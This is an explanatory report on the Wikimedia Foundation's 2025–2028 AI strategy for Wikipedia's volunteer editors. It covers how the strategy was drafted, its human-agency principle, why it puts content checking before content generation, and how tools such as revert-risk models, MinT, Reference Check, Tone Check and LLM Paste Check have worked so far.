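# The Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 AI Strategy for Wikipedia's Editors

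## Why did the Wikimedia Foundation write an AI strategy for editors?

On 30 April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the US nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published a strategy for using artificial intelligence (AI) to help the volunteers who write the encyclopedia. Chris Albon, the Foundation's director of machine learning, and Leila Zia, its head of research, wrote the strategy, which covers July 2025 to June 2028. In the blog post announcing it, *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia’s humans first*, they recalled being asked when AI would replace Wikipedia's human-curated knowledge, and answered that it would not. The Foundation would use AI to relieve volunteers of technical chores, chiefly in patrolling, finding information, translating and training newcomers.

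Before the strategy, the Foundation had run machine-learning tools on Wikipedia for about ten years without a general plan for them. It wrote one partly because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had made it easy to produce convincing text that volunteers then have to check. The Foundation's research, engineering and product staff also wanted a common direction. This second reason is better documented because the staff did much of their planning in public.

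### Who decides what on Wikipedia

The Foundation dates from 2003, two years after Wikipedia. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, describe their employer's work as hosting the infrastructure, raising money and developing tools for the volunteers. Editors, not the Foundation, write the articles. An editor is anyone who writes, corrects or discusses an article without pay. Some editors, called moderators or patrollers, spend much of their time reading new edits and undoing vandalism, mistakes and breaches of the rules.

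Every language edition has its own community of editors, who set its content rules by discussion and consensus. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for volunteers, quoted Phil Bradley-Schmieg, a lawyer for the Foundation, as writing that communities in over 300 languages govern almost every aspect of daily life on the site. He was arguing against British internet regulation and had good reason to stress the volunteers' independence. But his description fits what happened in March 2026, when English Wikipedia's editors, not the Foundation, prohibited most LLM-written article text.

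The Foundation controls Wikipedia's software and budget. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, oversees both the technical infrastructure and the product strategy, according to 404 Media's *How Wikipedia Will Survive in the Age of AI*. Volunteers can petition her department but do not run it. In spring 2026 the department disbanded Community Tech, the team that built features from a wishlist written by volunteers. In its June bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) presented this as one of several changes meant to fulfil more wishes and invited volunteers to discuss the wishlist's future.

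So a community can forbid a kind of text but cannot commission a tool, while the Foundation can build a tool but depends on editors to use it. This division of authority is not entirely fixed. In April 2025, the month of the AI strategy, the Foundation also planned to explore common standards for the neutrality policies of the different editions, and The Signpost (2025) called the implications for their autonomy unclear. AI fits the division awkwardly because the Foundation decides whether to build an AI feature, but the community also has a say once the feature affects the text of an article.

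### AI on Wikipedia before 2025

Automation on Wikipedia is nearly as old as the site. Since 2002, editors have allowed bots, programs that make edits automatically, provided that a human approves and supervises them. One of the first, rambot, turned US census data into short articles about towns. Editors soon used bots mainly to fight vandalism. ClueBot, introduced in 2007, identified likely vandalism with simple rules of thumb. Its 2010 successor, ClueBot NG, uses a neural network, a kind of program that learns to recognize vandalism from examples.

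The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), a project of the researcher Aaron Halfaker, launched in late 2015. It scores edits for quality so patrollers can check the most suspicious ones first. ORES does not change the site by itself. In a passage from the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, Richard Nevell of the charity Wikimedia UK says the important thing is that human editors decide how to act on the information.

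Editors had also long relied on outside machine translation services such as Google Translate and Yandex. In July 2023 the Foundation added its own, MinT (short for "Machine in Translation"), which uses several open-source translation models, including Meta's NLLB-200 and the University of Helsinki's OPUS. As the University of Edinburgh post explains, English Wikipedia's rules do not allow anyone to publish machine translation unless a person has edited it.

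Albon and Zia concede in the strategy that the Foundation had applied AI to editing only modestly, when an opportunity or a technology happened to turn up. They write that the Foundation had made no concerted effort to use AI to improve editors' work, because it had chosen to put other things first.

LLMs made that choice harder to maintain. On 6 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the volunteer Richard Knipel used it to draft a new Wikipedia article. Another early experimenter got a decent overview of a topic from it, but with invented citations. Princeton researchers later examined about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 and estimated that people had used AI to make roughly 5% of them. Although that share is small, patrollers cannot tell in advance which articles belong to it, and a false reference takes longer to check than an obscenity. The Foundation considered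 continuing with incidental uses of AI. According to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*, it rejected that option because it feared alienating users, losing relevance and leaving editors with more machine-written text than they could handle.

### How Albon and Zia drafted the strategy

The strategy began as a coordination task on Phabricator, a task tracker that Foundation staff use to organise their work and anyone can read. The first dated entry on its ticket, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Develop and write the AI Strategy Brief FY26-28* (2023), is from 10 July 2023. Zia gave the task medium priority and a deadline at the end of September. Its title then was "Align on high level direction of ML/AI development in the coming years" (ML is machine learning), which fairly describes her aim. No editor's request or complaint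 appears in these early entries.

When a colleague reminded Zia that the September deadline had passed, she reset it to April 2024, but that date passed too. In May 2024 she met Albon, Marshall Miller from the product side, and two other colleagues, Miriam Redi and Xiao Xiao, to work out how the research, machine-learning and product teams could collaborate better on AI. Serious writing began in July, when Zia raised the ticket's priority to high, added Albon as her partner, and reported that they had until 20 August to deliver a document to the organisation. The document would be part of a larger effort to explain what the product and technology department's strategic pillars meant in practice.

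A few weeks later they had written what is described in the log as "a first bad draft". They took comments on it until 12 August from anyone subscribed to the ticket, not just the research team. They also took their main open questions to Wikimania, the yearly conference of Wikimedia volunteers and staff, and got feedback they considered relatively extensive. They then overhauled the brief and presented it to the Foundation's leadership on 20 August, and later to the research team and a few other internal audiences.

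The Foundation's direction was still unsettled that summer. Zia had raised the idea that it should avoid investing in natural language processing (software that handles human language) for the next few years unless it had very strong reasons. Isaac, a colleague on the research team, asked what she meant by investing, noting that about half of the team's model development was in this area and that the machine-learning engineers were putting heavy work into hosting LLMs. Zia answered that the line was an example to help people think, not a decision. Nine months later, she and Albon announced a strategy built around the areas where, in their view, generative AI excels.

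### Many languages or few

The longest discussion on the ticket concerned languages. Zia and Albon had asked for the minimum number of languages Wikipedia must support to reach 90% of the world's population with encyclopedic content. Xiao said the Foundation could aim for either a "pretty good" experience in as many languages as possible or a "very very good" one in a minimal set. Engineers need to know which, because the choice affects how they train a model, what data they must find, how they test the result and how much they must maintain afterwards. Zia agreed that the question deserved more thought, and added that the Foundation might take one position if the minimum was very large and another if it was small.

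Isaac thought the answer could differ between tools, and that some functions are basic enough that the Foundation should push for them in as many languages as it can. Machine translation is the clearest example, although many languages have almost no digital text outside Wikipedia to train a model on. Isaac also included optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into searchable text and so lets a community digitise its own books, and tokenization, which splits text into the units that search depends on.

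For more specialised tools, Isaac thought it was enough to design the model so that languages are easy to add, and to keep the staff needed to add one when a community asks. A model that suggests short descriptions of articles worked in 25 languages at the time, and Isaac saw no urgency to extend it past 200. Many small editions probably do not need a vandalism detector. For those that do, the Foundation's "revert-risk" models, successors in spirit to ORES, include a version that works in any language.

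Isaac recommended that the Foundation approach LLMs the way its language team had approached Content Translation, a tool for translating articles. When open models were too weak or too expensive to host, the team connected the tool to outside services, set rules for keeping the translation data open, and used proxies to protect editors' privacy. Once good open models existed, the team began hosting them itself, and no community had to commit to a single model at any point.

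Help on request seems a better answer than either of Xiao's alternatives, since a translation model and a vandalism model may differ greatly in how useful they are to a wiki with a few dozen active editors. But it favours communities that know what to request and have someone with the time to do it. Zia replied that Isaac's comments had informed the draft, but the discussion on the ticket ended without a ruling.

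### The narrowing to editors

Up to this point the brief had also covered readers. Isaac argued in comments that the Foundation need not build every AI-assisted way of reading Wikipedia itself. It could define what any such product must keep, such as attribution and probably citations, and supply the underlying search technology. Isaac made an exception for translation, arguing that the Foundation itself had to give readers easy access to articles from other languages because no community can write and maintain articles on everything.

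Most of that was cut in September 2024, when Deckelmann and Miller, by then senior director of product, told the authors to concentrate on editors. A separate AI strategy for readers would follow, probably between March and June 2025. The log contains no reason for the request. Zia, who renamed the ticket on 13 September, welcomed the smaller scope and expected to need two weeks of hard work to adapt the text. The work took longer, and the deadline moved to December and then to February 2025, when she described the strategy as stable apart from some open comments, an acknowledgements section and a communication plan. The strategy was published nearly three months later on the Foundation's blog Diff, the movement's coordination site Meta-Wiki and the research repository Figshare.

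The readers' strategy does not appear to have been published. The research team planned its share of the follow-up work on another public ticket, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Develop, maintain, and see the execution of a Research roadmap* (2025). Its entries run through the second half of 2025, past the promised date, and mention only the strategy for editors. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from January 2026, traces the Foundation's AI priorities to a mid-2024 impact assessment, the 2025 strategy and its announcement, and a description of the research team's work on human-centred AI. It does not list a readers' strategy. A draft may still exist, or the plan may have gone ahead under another name.

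The Foundation continued to think about readers. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) reports that at Wikimania 2026 the Foundation presented a plan to keep the encyclopedia from losing visibility to chatbots, which use its articles without always sending back readers, contributors or income. But that plan addresses a threat from other companies' AI, whereas the strategy promised in 2024 was meant to guide the Foundation's own. The lack of a readers' strategy mattered by June 2025, when the period set aside for writing it was ending and the Foundation prepared to test AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Editors objected, and Miller announced a pause, according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*.

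### Who had a say

Ordinary editors had little chance to influence the strategy. The ticket was public from the start, and editors who knew of it could subscribe, read the draft and comment, but for three weeks at most, in the summer of 2024. Volunteers at Wikimania could speak to the authors in person, though the log does not record who did, what they said or what changed as a result. Everyone named in the log as shaping the text worked for the Foundation.

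The Foundation had consulted more widely on its 2024–25 annual plan. According to its guide to that plan, it began with conversations between staff, board members and volunteers around the world. Deckelmann then used the wikis, where editors already spend their time, to invite comments on her department's proposed objectives. Zia's ticket contains no comparable invitation for the AI strategy.

The timing of the consultation weakened it further. The comment period and Wikimania both came before Deckelmann and Miller narrowed the strategy to editors, so outsiders responded to a document about AI on Wikipedia in general. The log shows no second open call after that change. The Foundation was within its rights, since it didn't need permission to plan its own software, but most of the editors the strategy was meant to serve probably first saw it when it was finished.

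## What does the strategy commit the Foundation to, and on what reasoning?

The strategy commits the Foundation to concentrating its AI work on four kinds of help for editors, following a short list of principles, and prioritizing tools for checking content over tools for producing it. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* finds both an idealistic and a practical reason for this choice. The idealistic reason is that Wikipedia should remain human-made on a web with more and more misinformation. McKay, in *Wikipedia Says It Will Use AI to Empower Editors, Not Replace Them*, quotes Albon and Zia as betting that people will want "real people to be the arbiters of knowledge". The practical reason, which explains more of the strategy's detail, is that volunteers can check only so many articles a day.

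### The four areas

The strategy puts moderators and patrollers first. The announcement, as The Living Library reproduces it, promises them workflows that "automate tedious tasks" in support of content integrity, which means keeping articles accurate, neutral and sourced. TWiT's *Wikipedia's AI Strategy*, a write-up of an interview with Zia, gives identifying vandalism and locating outdated references as examples. A patroller would still decide whether to undo the edit or replace the reference. But even spotting vandalism takes some judgment, because a newcomer's clumsy first edit can look like sabotage. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) cites earlier research in which anti-vandalism bots drove newcomers away by reverting good-faith edits, so it matters a good deal whether a tool only flags an edit or also reverts it.

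The Foundation also wants to make information on Wikipedia easier for editors to find, so that they have more time for discussion and consensus. AI would do the searching, perhaps for the rule that governs a dispute or for an earlier debate on the same question, and editors would still discuss the dispute and decide. Some editors may use the saved time to write more articles instead.

Under the strategy, software would translate and adapt articles on common topics that many editions need, such as photosynthesis, giving editors more time for local topics that they know better than anyone else. Adapting an article is harder than translating it. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault, an LLM tool that a Korean volunteer developed with the charity Wikimedia Korea. Editors use it mainly to translate English articles. One administrator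 told them that English Wikipedia allows an athlete to be described as "one of the world's best" if the description has a source, but that Korean Wikipedia's neutrality rule does not. The same administrator had to correct Central Asian names that English Wikipedia spells after their Russian forms.

This administrator also noticed more editors treating English layouts and styles as correct. Others worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a copy of the English edition, and the community held an event for writing about local subjects. One editor travelled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to gather photographs and materials. Albon and Zia hoped translation tools would give editors time for this kind of work, but in Korea it was partly meant to counter too much translation.

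The last area is "guided mentorship" for newcomers. An AI guide could explain the rules and suggest suitable first tasks, while experienced editors would still judge whether a contribution is good enough. The phrase leaves unclear whether the software would assist human mentors or do the mentoring itself. The difference matters because, as *LLMs in Wikipedia* points out, LLMs are not designed to follow Wikipedia's norms as older editing tools are, so users must judge whether the output is acceptable. Newcomers are the least able to do that. Song and colleagues found that nearly 80% of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it. One of the few newcomers learned about WikiVault from a human mentor and thought he might have given up on Wikipedia without it.

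### What the principles allow and exclude

The strategy's main principle is human agency, which TechSpot describes as a priority over full automation. Under this principle, a tool can rank suspicious edits or draft a translation for an editor to correct, but it can't take over editorial decisions. Some automatic editing is presumably still allowed, since volunteers have let bots revert obvious vandalism for years.

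Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, defended human control on narrower grounds in June 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports his view that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing. Newer models hallucinate (confidently state falsehoods) less often, but Wales still called the problem "very, very bad". His objection weakens as models become more accurate. Albon and Zia's bet on people as arbiters does not depend on accuracy in the same way, and could hold even if a model made no mistakes.

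Transparency means at least that editors can find out what a tool does and where someone has used it. Song and colleagues describe two precedents. The designers of ORES, an edit-scoring service from 2015, let editors inspect and contest its scores. WikiVault, unlike ordinary chatbots, tags every Wikipedia edit made with it, so patrollers can find those edits and researchers can count them.

The strategy also calls for a nuanced approach to languages, its least definite principle. It permits different tools for different editions, so it leaves open the question that Zia's colleagues debated on the ticket in 2024. Smaller editions warrant caution. A veteran Korean editor told Song and colleagues that Korean Wikipedia had about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors, or about four times as many articles per active contributor as the English edition.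 A research project at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) is examining whether floods of AI-made misinformation could overwhelm editors, particularly on non-English editions.

Data Phoenix reports that the Foundation's existing policies and values, including privacy and human rights, also apply to its AI work. This probably matters most when the Foundation chooses between running a model itself and sending editors' text to an outside company.

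### Borrowing models instead of building one

The Foundation prefers open-source models, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* explains that it also accepts open-weight models because its resources are limited. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, though its developer may withhold the code or the training data. The Foundation can host such a model on its own servers, and no supplier can switch off its copy. But it may be unable to find out what texts the model was trained on, or why it does badly in a particular language.

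This preference does not ban commercial services, some of which editors already used for translation. The Foundation had apparently not chosen specific models when the strategy came out, according to heise online's *For Support*.

Albon and Zia decided against building a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. McKay reports that the Foundation lacks the resources to train one from scratch. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* argues instead for a Wikimedia model that is open, democratically governed and responsibly designed. Such a model would have given the movement a say over training data, which it cannot have with a model built by others. But the Foundation, a nonprofit, would also have had to pay for successors to keep the model from becoming outdated.

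The Foundation has cheaper ways to influence open models. Open Future notes that translations made with the Foundation's tool and corrected by editors go into OPUS, an open collection of translated texts. They are especially valuable for training models in rare languages.

### The two rejected options

One of the two alternatives the Foundation considered was to keep using AI only incidentally. It rejected this because it feared alienating users, becoming irrelevant and overloading editors with machine-written text. The first two fears are guesses about how people will behave. The third is a more solid reason, because outsiders can submit machine-written text whether or not the Foundation builds anything, and editors without better tools would have to deal with it by hand.

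The alternative was to invest mainly in AI-assisted writing of new content. Data Phoenix reports that the Foundation's objections to this were bias, hallucinations, the hidden human labour behind AI output, and the risk of discouraging its volunteers. Song and colleagues support the point about labour, concluding from earlier research that automation usually moves work instead of removing it, since volunteers must judge whatever a system flags or produces. This objection also applies, though less heavily, to the Foundation's chosen course, since a vandalism detector's false alarms take up patrollers' time.

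Whether AI writing tools discourage volunteers depends on who controls the tools. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that communities have often resisted full automation and preferred to keep oversight. By contrast, two editors used WikiVault by choice and stayed in charge of the result. One, a Korean editor, used it to translate an article they had put off for two decades. The other enjoyed translating by hand but was happy to use the tool when tired.

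### Can editors keep up?

The strongest reason for putting content integrity before content generation is that editors can check only so much new content. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Albon and Zia write that if the Foundation invests heavily in generation first, "the new content will overwhelm the capacity of the editors to moderate them". A backlog grows whenever articles arrive faster than editors check them, even if most of the articles are good.

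Here is an example with invented numbers. The volunteers of one edition spend 40 hours a day checking new articles, at 30 minutes each, so they check 80 a day. If 100 arrive daily, 20 go unchecked, and after 30 days the backlog is 600. A tool that halves the checking time lets the volunteers check 160 a day, 60 more than arrive, so they clear the backlog in ten days.

Now suppose that the Foundation could also offer a writing tool that doubles the number of new articles. Starting from no backlog, the four possible choices lead to these results:

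| Tools introduced (invented numbers) | Articles arriving per day | Articles editors can check per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 600 |
| Checking tool only | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| Writing tool only | 200 | 80 | 3,600 |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 1,200 |

If editors already write faster than they can check, doubling the speed of both makes the backlog grow twice as fast as it would with neither tool. To keep it from growing faster, they have to speed up checking by more than writing, which is a good reason to start with checking.

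Human agency also limits how much a tool can help. Suppose editors spend 20 of the 30 minutes looking things up and 10 judging what to do. Even if software did all the looking up, they could check no more than 240 articles a day. To check more, the edition would need more volunteers, or the volunteers would have to hand over some of the judging.

The best-known evidence from when Albon and Zia were writing is the Princeton estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set the detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles written before March 2022, when few people used LLMs. One detector, GPTZero, flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting 1 percentage point for false alarms leaves 4.36%, which is a lower bound because they could not tell how many AI-written articles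 the detectors missed.

Flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general. Both detectors flagged the same 45 articles, of which eight advertised a business or other organization and eight pushed a viewpoint, often on a divisive political topic. Articles like these probably take longer to check than average, so an estimate that assumes equal checking times would understate the burden. Still, about one article in 23 is a small share. Brooks and colleagues measured the articles coming in but not how fast patrollers checked them, so their figures can't show whether editors were falling behind.

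The pressure has probably grown since. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate covers the whole web and provides little evidence about Wikipedia's own articles. But editors check articles against web sources, and they now have more reason to doubt those sources too. According to *Editorial Alignment* (2026), English Wikipedia's editors cited the strain on volunteer review as one reason for restricting LLM text in March 2026.

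Korean Wikipedia comes closer to a real test. Song and colleagues found that between May 2025 and February 2026, only 55 editors used WikiVault to create 7,607 articles, or 11.1% of all new ones. Reviewing did not keep pace with the new articles. Some editors compared each translation closely with the original, while one usually published first and planned to review later. Another counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Volunteers formed a team to work through the backlog, but it persisted, and on 23 February 2026 the community set a daily limit on each person's use of the tool.

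This is largely what the capacity argument predicts, but nearly all the articles were translations, which the strategy counts as help for editors and not as content generation. Translated articles still need checking, so the Foundation could overload a community with a tool from its own approved list. The Korean editors also showed that a community can limit how fast articles arrive instead of having to check them faster. They kept a tool they valued, and the editor who proposed the limit did so partly out of fear of a complete ban on AI. The interviews may give a somewhat too favorable picture of WikiVault, since Song and colleagues spoke only to people who had used it, and one author is a member of Wikimedia Korea, which funded it.

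### Generation deferred, not excluded

Albon and Zia add that the balance between moderation and new content "might well shift in time" as needs change. McKay stresses that the Foundation refuses to replace editors with generated content, while The Decoder notes that such content may come later. Both are right, because the strategy rules out replacing editors but only postpones investment in AI writing tools.

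In the invented example, an edition with the checking tool could take in up to 160 articles a day without falling behind, so if only 100 arrived, it could handle 60 more. Some experienced editors might welcome help in producing them. Brooks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such editors tried an LLM system for writing Wikipedia-like articles, and all of them expected it to help them prepare to write. The Foundation could not introduce such help alone, since each community decides what text it accepts.

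### Vague promises and a yearly review

heise online quoted the promise to automate tedious tasks for moderators and added: "Whatever that means in concrete terms." As a criticism of the announcement, this is fair. Zia's examples of vandalism and outdated references help a little, but the four areas as announced contain no figure, deadline or named product. A patroller can't tell from them how much time the Foundation hopes to save, or by when.

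One reason to keep a three-year plan general is that named products would date quickly. Another is that the Foundation's teams plan their projects separately, as the research team did on its public roadmap ticket. But the plan could set targets without naming products. For instance, the Foundation could promise to halve the time that new articles wait for a first check and remain free to choose the model.

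McKay reports that the Foundation plans to review the strategy every year, and sooner if there is a major breakthrough in AI. The three-year strategy therefore allows for two regular reviews before it expires, around mid-2026 and mid-2027. Those are the obvious times to ask whether the balance has shifted towards generation. To answer that, the Foundation would need to know how many articles each edition receives, how many of them editors check and how many are waiting. A better model would not be enough to show a shift, because outsiders can use the same model to submit more articles.

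## Which tools have followed, and how well do they work?

Since April 2025 the Foundation has released or extended several tools for editors, though it began work on many of them before the strategy. The tool with the strongest results, a prompt that appears when a newcomer has not cited a source, dates from early 2024 and uses no AI. The most clearly successful AI tool so far is an exercise in which newcomers rewrite promotional passages. The Foundation has measured newcomers' edits much more closely than patrollers' workload, although the strategy puts patrollers first.

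| Tool | What it does | Who runs it | Early milestone | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert-risk models | Score edits for patrollers | Foundation | In use by 2024 | Yes |
| Content Translation with MinT | Drafts translations | Foundation | MinT added in 2023 | Yes |
| Reference Check | Prompts for missing citations | Foundation | Trial in February 2024 | No |
| Tone Check | Warns about promotional wording | Foundation | In development by December 2024 | Yes |
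| Paste Check | Asks about pasted text | Foundation | Trial in October 2025 | No |
| AI-text filter | Flags possible AI text | English Wikipedia's volunteers | December 2025 | No |
| Revise Tone | Gives newcomers passages to rewrite | Foundation | Trial in March 2026 | Yes |
| LLM Paste Check | Warns about pasted chatbot text | Foundation | Engineering began in March 2026 | No |

Even the later tools may not have resulted from the strategy. Staff tickets for Paste Check and Revise Tone cite a yearly target for newcomers' edits, which the Foundation might have set without it.

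### Moderation

A revert-risk model estimates how likely editors are to revert an edit. The Foundation trains it on past edits that editors either kept or reverted. When someone saves a new edit, the model scores it using features such as how much text and how many references have changed. Like the older ORES scores, these scores help patrollers decide which edits to read first. On some Wikipedia editions, a Foundation tool called Automoderator reverts edits that score above a threshold chosen by the community.

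The score predicts what editors will do, so if they have been too quick to revert newcomers, the model will learn that too. A related model from the Wikimedia Foundation rates a cited website by how long citations to it tend to survive. This could help patrollers find weak references, but a citation can also survive because nobody has checked it.

Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edition receives 10,000 edits a day and has a detector that catches 90% of bad edits but also wrongly flags 5% of good ones. How far patrollers can trust a flag depends on how many of the edits are bad:

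| Bad edits among 10,000 (invented numbers) | Bad edits flagged | Good edits flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1,800 (18%) | 1,620 | 410 | 80% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but in the first, automatically reverting every flagged edit would undo more than five good edits for every bad one. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.5% of good edits but catch only half the bad ones. In the first row, about half of its flags would then be right, and 50 bad edits would get through. That is why, with most detectors, a person decides whether to revert, and why a tool that reverts automatically needs a high threshold.

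The lowest and highest rates in the table are plausible. In early 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation counted about 82% of desktop edits as constructive, meaning that nobody reverted them within 48 hours. The other 18% or so were reverted. AI text seems to be rarer. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the influence of LLMs on articles at about 1% in certain categories. So a detector for AI text probably needs more human checking than an equally accurate detector for ordinary bad edits. In "Signs of AI writing", their guide to the habits of chatbot prose, Wikipedia volunteers similarly warn editors not to rely solely on AI detectors.

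English Wikipedia's volunteers also maintain edit filters, which check each edit against rules the volunteers write. They added a filter for possible AI-generated text on 5 December 2025 and another for possible AI-sourced citations on 16 September 2026. Volunteers can update the rules as chatbots change, without waiting for the Foundation to retrain a model.

The Foundation's newest tool for this problem, LLM Paste Check, looks for hidden metadata that popular chatbots attach to text copied from them, rather than judging the prose. If it finds this metadata when someone pastes text into Wikipedia's visual editor, it displays a card about possible AI-generated content. The user can then remove the text or keep it. The check became standard on English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026 and on all other editions on 8 October.

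This method should produce few false alarms, but it misses many cases. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, the team acknowledges that the metadata keeps changing and that the card will sometimes fail to appear. It still expected the check to make newcomers pause and to help patrollers find edits worth a closer look. One volunteer who tried a prototype on a phone found that pasting from the clipboard, the usual way, did not trigger the card. Using the paste button triggered it for text from Gemini, but for text from Claude and ChatGPT only if the volunteer had selected the text by hand instead of using the chatbot's copy button. The team may have fixed some of these problems before the release, but it can't prevent the simplest workaround, which is to retype the text.

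### Finding information and errors

Editors have seen the least change in search. Ordinary search matches words, whereas semantic search turns a question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An editor could search for "may I cite a company's own website" and find the relevant rule even if it is worded differently.

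The movement's best-known experiment is on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts. In 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German charity that develops Wikidata, added semantic search to it with the companies DataStax and Jina AI. The project was mainly meant to make the data easier for LLMs to use, so it helps AI developers more directly than someone looking for an old talk-page debate. The Foundation's own search experiments have not yet shown how much time they save editors.

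Tilman Bayer, a volunteer, has provided more concrete evidence about how well AI finds errors. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a month of English Wikipedia's featured articles, which other editors had already reviewed to the site's highest standard. GPT-5 flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them (68%). That is a good yield for articles of this quality, and the list was short enough for one person to check.

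Bayer's test does not show how many errors GPT-5 missed, and the model might find errors at a quite different rate in the millions of articles that nobody has reviewed as closely. The test also relied on a commercial model, which the Foundation could not host on its own servers. Still, Bayer's method fits the strategy's principle of human agency.

### Translation

The Foundation's Content Translation tool is about a decade older than the strategy. An editor chooses an article and a target language, and the tool displays the original next to an empty draft. For each paragraph, the editor can request a machine translation from MinT, the Foundation's own service, or from an outside service where available. The tool carries over links and references where it can, and the editor corrects the text. If too much of the machine translation remains unchanged, the tool warns the editor or prevents publication.

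That last step measures how much of the text an editor has changed, which is only a rough sign of how carefully they have read it. A good translation may need few corrections, and an editor can heavily rewrite a bad one without opening any sources. MinT's models are built for translation, whereas a general chatbot given the same article may produce fluent text that adds a sentence or rearranges the citations.

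In early 2026, 404 Media reported that English Wikipedia's editors had found this kind of damage, including invented or misplaced sourcing, in AI-translated articles. The translations came from a project of the Open Knowledge Association, an independent nonprofit that pays people to translate articles and has them use commercial chatbots. The errors are therefore not evidence against MinT, but they are relevant to the strategy's plan to have software translate common topics. A patroller who reads only the target language will see a footnote in the right place and have little reason to suspect it. To find the error, someone has to open the source, or at least compare the translation with the original.

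### Newcomers

The Foundation has done its most careful testing on Edit Check, a set of prompts that appear while someone is writing, mainly for people with 100 or fewer edits. The oldest, Reference Check, appears when a newcomer tries to publish more than 50 characters of new article text without a reference. It shows a card inviting them to add one, which they can decline and give a reason.

*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reported on a trial at 11 Wikipedias between February and April 2024. The software randomly assigned half of the users to a group that could receive the prompt. In that group, 42.4% of edits adding new content included a new reference and remained in place for 48 hours, compared with 19% in the other group. However, people who saw the prompt were 10% less likely to finish their edit, and about 24% less likely on phones.

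English Wikipedia had not taken part, and its volunteers asked for the tool several times. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* describes a separate trial there from 8 November to 8 December 2025. Across everyone in the two groups, the share of new-content edits with a surviving reference rose from 56.3% to 68.3%, and on mobile from 22.0% to 47.8%. The most dramatic result was that edits on mobile were 17.5 times as likely to gain a reference when the card appeared. That comparison is less fair because the card appears only when a reference is missing, so it leaves out people who had already added one.

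The revert rate also fell among edits where the card appeared, from 43.6% to 33.3% on mobile and from 24.5% to 22.1% on desktop. Under the most cautious statistical model, this drop could be due to chance. It is clearer that some people gave up, since the completion rate fell from 94.0% to 87.6% on desktop and from 74.1% to 69.4% on mobile. The Foundation decided to enable the check on English Wikipedia and left volunteers to discuss the settings.

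The evidence for Paste Check is weaker. It prompts newcomers who paste at least 50 characters from elsewhere to say whether they wrote the text, because pasted text often breaches copyright. It does not appear for text from word processors such as Microsoft Word. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Paste Check*, the revert rate fell from 10.5% to 8.6% in a trial in October and November 2025, but this could have been chance. On mobile the rate rose from 15.5% to 18.6%, which was also inconclusive. People kept the pasted text in 56% of the edits where the prompt appeared.

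Before the trial, the team decided to expand Paste Check even if it had no effect, as long as it didn't disrupt editing. That is a low standard, since every extra card takes up some of a newcomer's patience. The team set a higher standard for Tone Check, planning to pause and investigate if that tool had no effect, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*.

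Tone Check is the first Edit Check to use machine learning. According to Wikipedia's Tone Check page, it uses BERT, a small language model, to detect promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording in new text. If the model finds any, a card suggests that the writer revise it, and the writer may decline. The model does not supply a replacement. After volunteers helped identify cases the model handled badly, the Wikimedia Foundation changed the card to make it clearer that the model might be wrong.

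The trial of Tone Check began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*, the check appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits with new content (9%) in the first two weeks. Writers dismissed it at least once in 57% of those edits. When writers revised their text, their edits were reverted at almost half the rate of comparable edits without the check. But people willing to take advice may have been more careful to begin with, and 125 edits is a small sample.

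Neisler finished the final analysis in February 2026, and the Foundation then made Tone Check standard on the three trial editions. Since the plan called for a pause if the check had no effect, the final results were presumably favourable. Releasing it on all editions was still an open task after that.

### Practice tasks

The same model powers Revise Tone, which gives newcomers existing passages to improve rather than correcting their own edits. Software runs the model over published articles and collects passages that may be promotional. A newcomer who opens the task sees one of these passages highlighted, reads advice on neutral wording and decides how to rewrite it. They can leave the passage alone if the model was wrong.

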